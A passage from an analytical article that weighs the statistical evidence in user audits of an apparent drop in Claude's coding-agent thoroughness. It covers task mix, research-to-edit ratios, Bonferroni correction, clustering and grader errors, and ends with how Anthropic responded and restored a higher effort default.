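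They also did very different work. Vanik left agents working on compilers and graphics drivers for half an hour or more, with over 5,000 words of project rules to follow. Christie's tasks with Opus 4.6 had a median length of about a minute, and more than a third were trivial. A loss of reasoning too small to notice in a quick task could ruin a long run.

It is hard to say what a good ratio of research calls to code-changing calls would be. Christie's shares work out to a ratio of about two with Opus 4.6, the model he found more thorough. Vanik's ratio was 8.7 in the good period and 2.8 even in the degraded one. A ratio that looks alarmingly low for one person's work can be normal for another's, though the two audits may also classify some tools differently.

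Christie is more careful than Vanik about chance findings. He ran 529 statistical tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about 26 of them would appear to show a difference even if the models were identical. He therefore also applied a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. 141 results passed this stricter threshold, including 21 that compared all the tasks together.

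The fall in rewrites wasn't one of the 21, although Christie lists it among the five most noticeable differences. Its adjusted *p*-value was 0.0528, which he classes as non-significant. His test compared tasks rather than individual edits. If every edit were independent, the gap between 18.2% and 11.6% would be almost six standard errors wide, which would be overwhelming evidence. But rewrites tend to come in chains within a single task, so a few difficult tasks can have a large effect on these percentages.

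Treating tasks as independent can still overstate the evidence, as Christie acknowledges. His 937 tasks with Opus 4.6 came from 189 sessions over 13 days, or about 72 tasks a day. If tasks from the same day were slightly alike, with a *ρ* of 0.05, the design effect would be about 4.6, and the 937 tasks would carry as much information as about 200 independent ones. A productive fortnight or one absorbing project could also influence all 937 tasks. And because they all came from one person, they can't show how much the difference between the models varies from user to user.

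Christie also checked some of his model graders by hand. An early version of one flagged 59 cases of a dissatisfied user, of which 73% to 93% were false alarms, depending on the model. The grader had flagged ordinary instructions, such as "fix" in a message to a subagent, as complaints. He replaced it with a method that also looked for signs of dissatisfaction in the edits. Even the final labels are hard to reconcile. With the newer model, the share of tasks labelled complete rose from 39% to 61%, while the share labelled as well executed fell from 31.5% to 22.3%.

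### How much of the audit holds up

The audit shows that Vanik's sessions changed substantially, starting in February. Claude read fewer files for each edit and wrote shorter blocks of thinking, and Vanik interrupted it more often. A decline in the assistant itself is a plausible explanation, especially given what Cherny found in the other user's transcripts, but the new model and the much larger workload could also explain much of the change. The audit wrongly presents the hiding of thinking as the turning point, and its figures for wasted requests and for the script are much weaker evidence than they appear.

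The audit did bring the problem wider attention. Axios describes Laurenzo's complaint as widely shared, and Cherny responded with a detailed public explanation and promised to test higher effort for business customers. Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7, when discussion of the complaint peaked, but says only that it acted after hearing from more customers.

There is less reason to credit the audit with finding the three faults. Anthropic was already investigating complaints in early March, about a month before Laurenzo filed hers. It thanks the people who used the feedback command or posted specific examples it could reproduce for making it possible to identify and fix the problems, but doesn't name them. The audit consisted mainly of counts from private logs, which Anthropic could not have reproduced.
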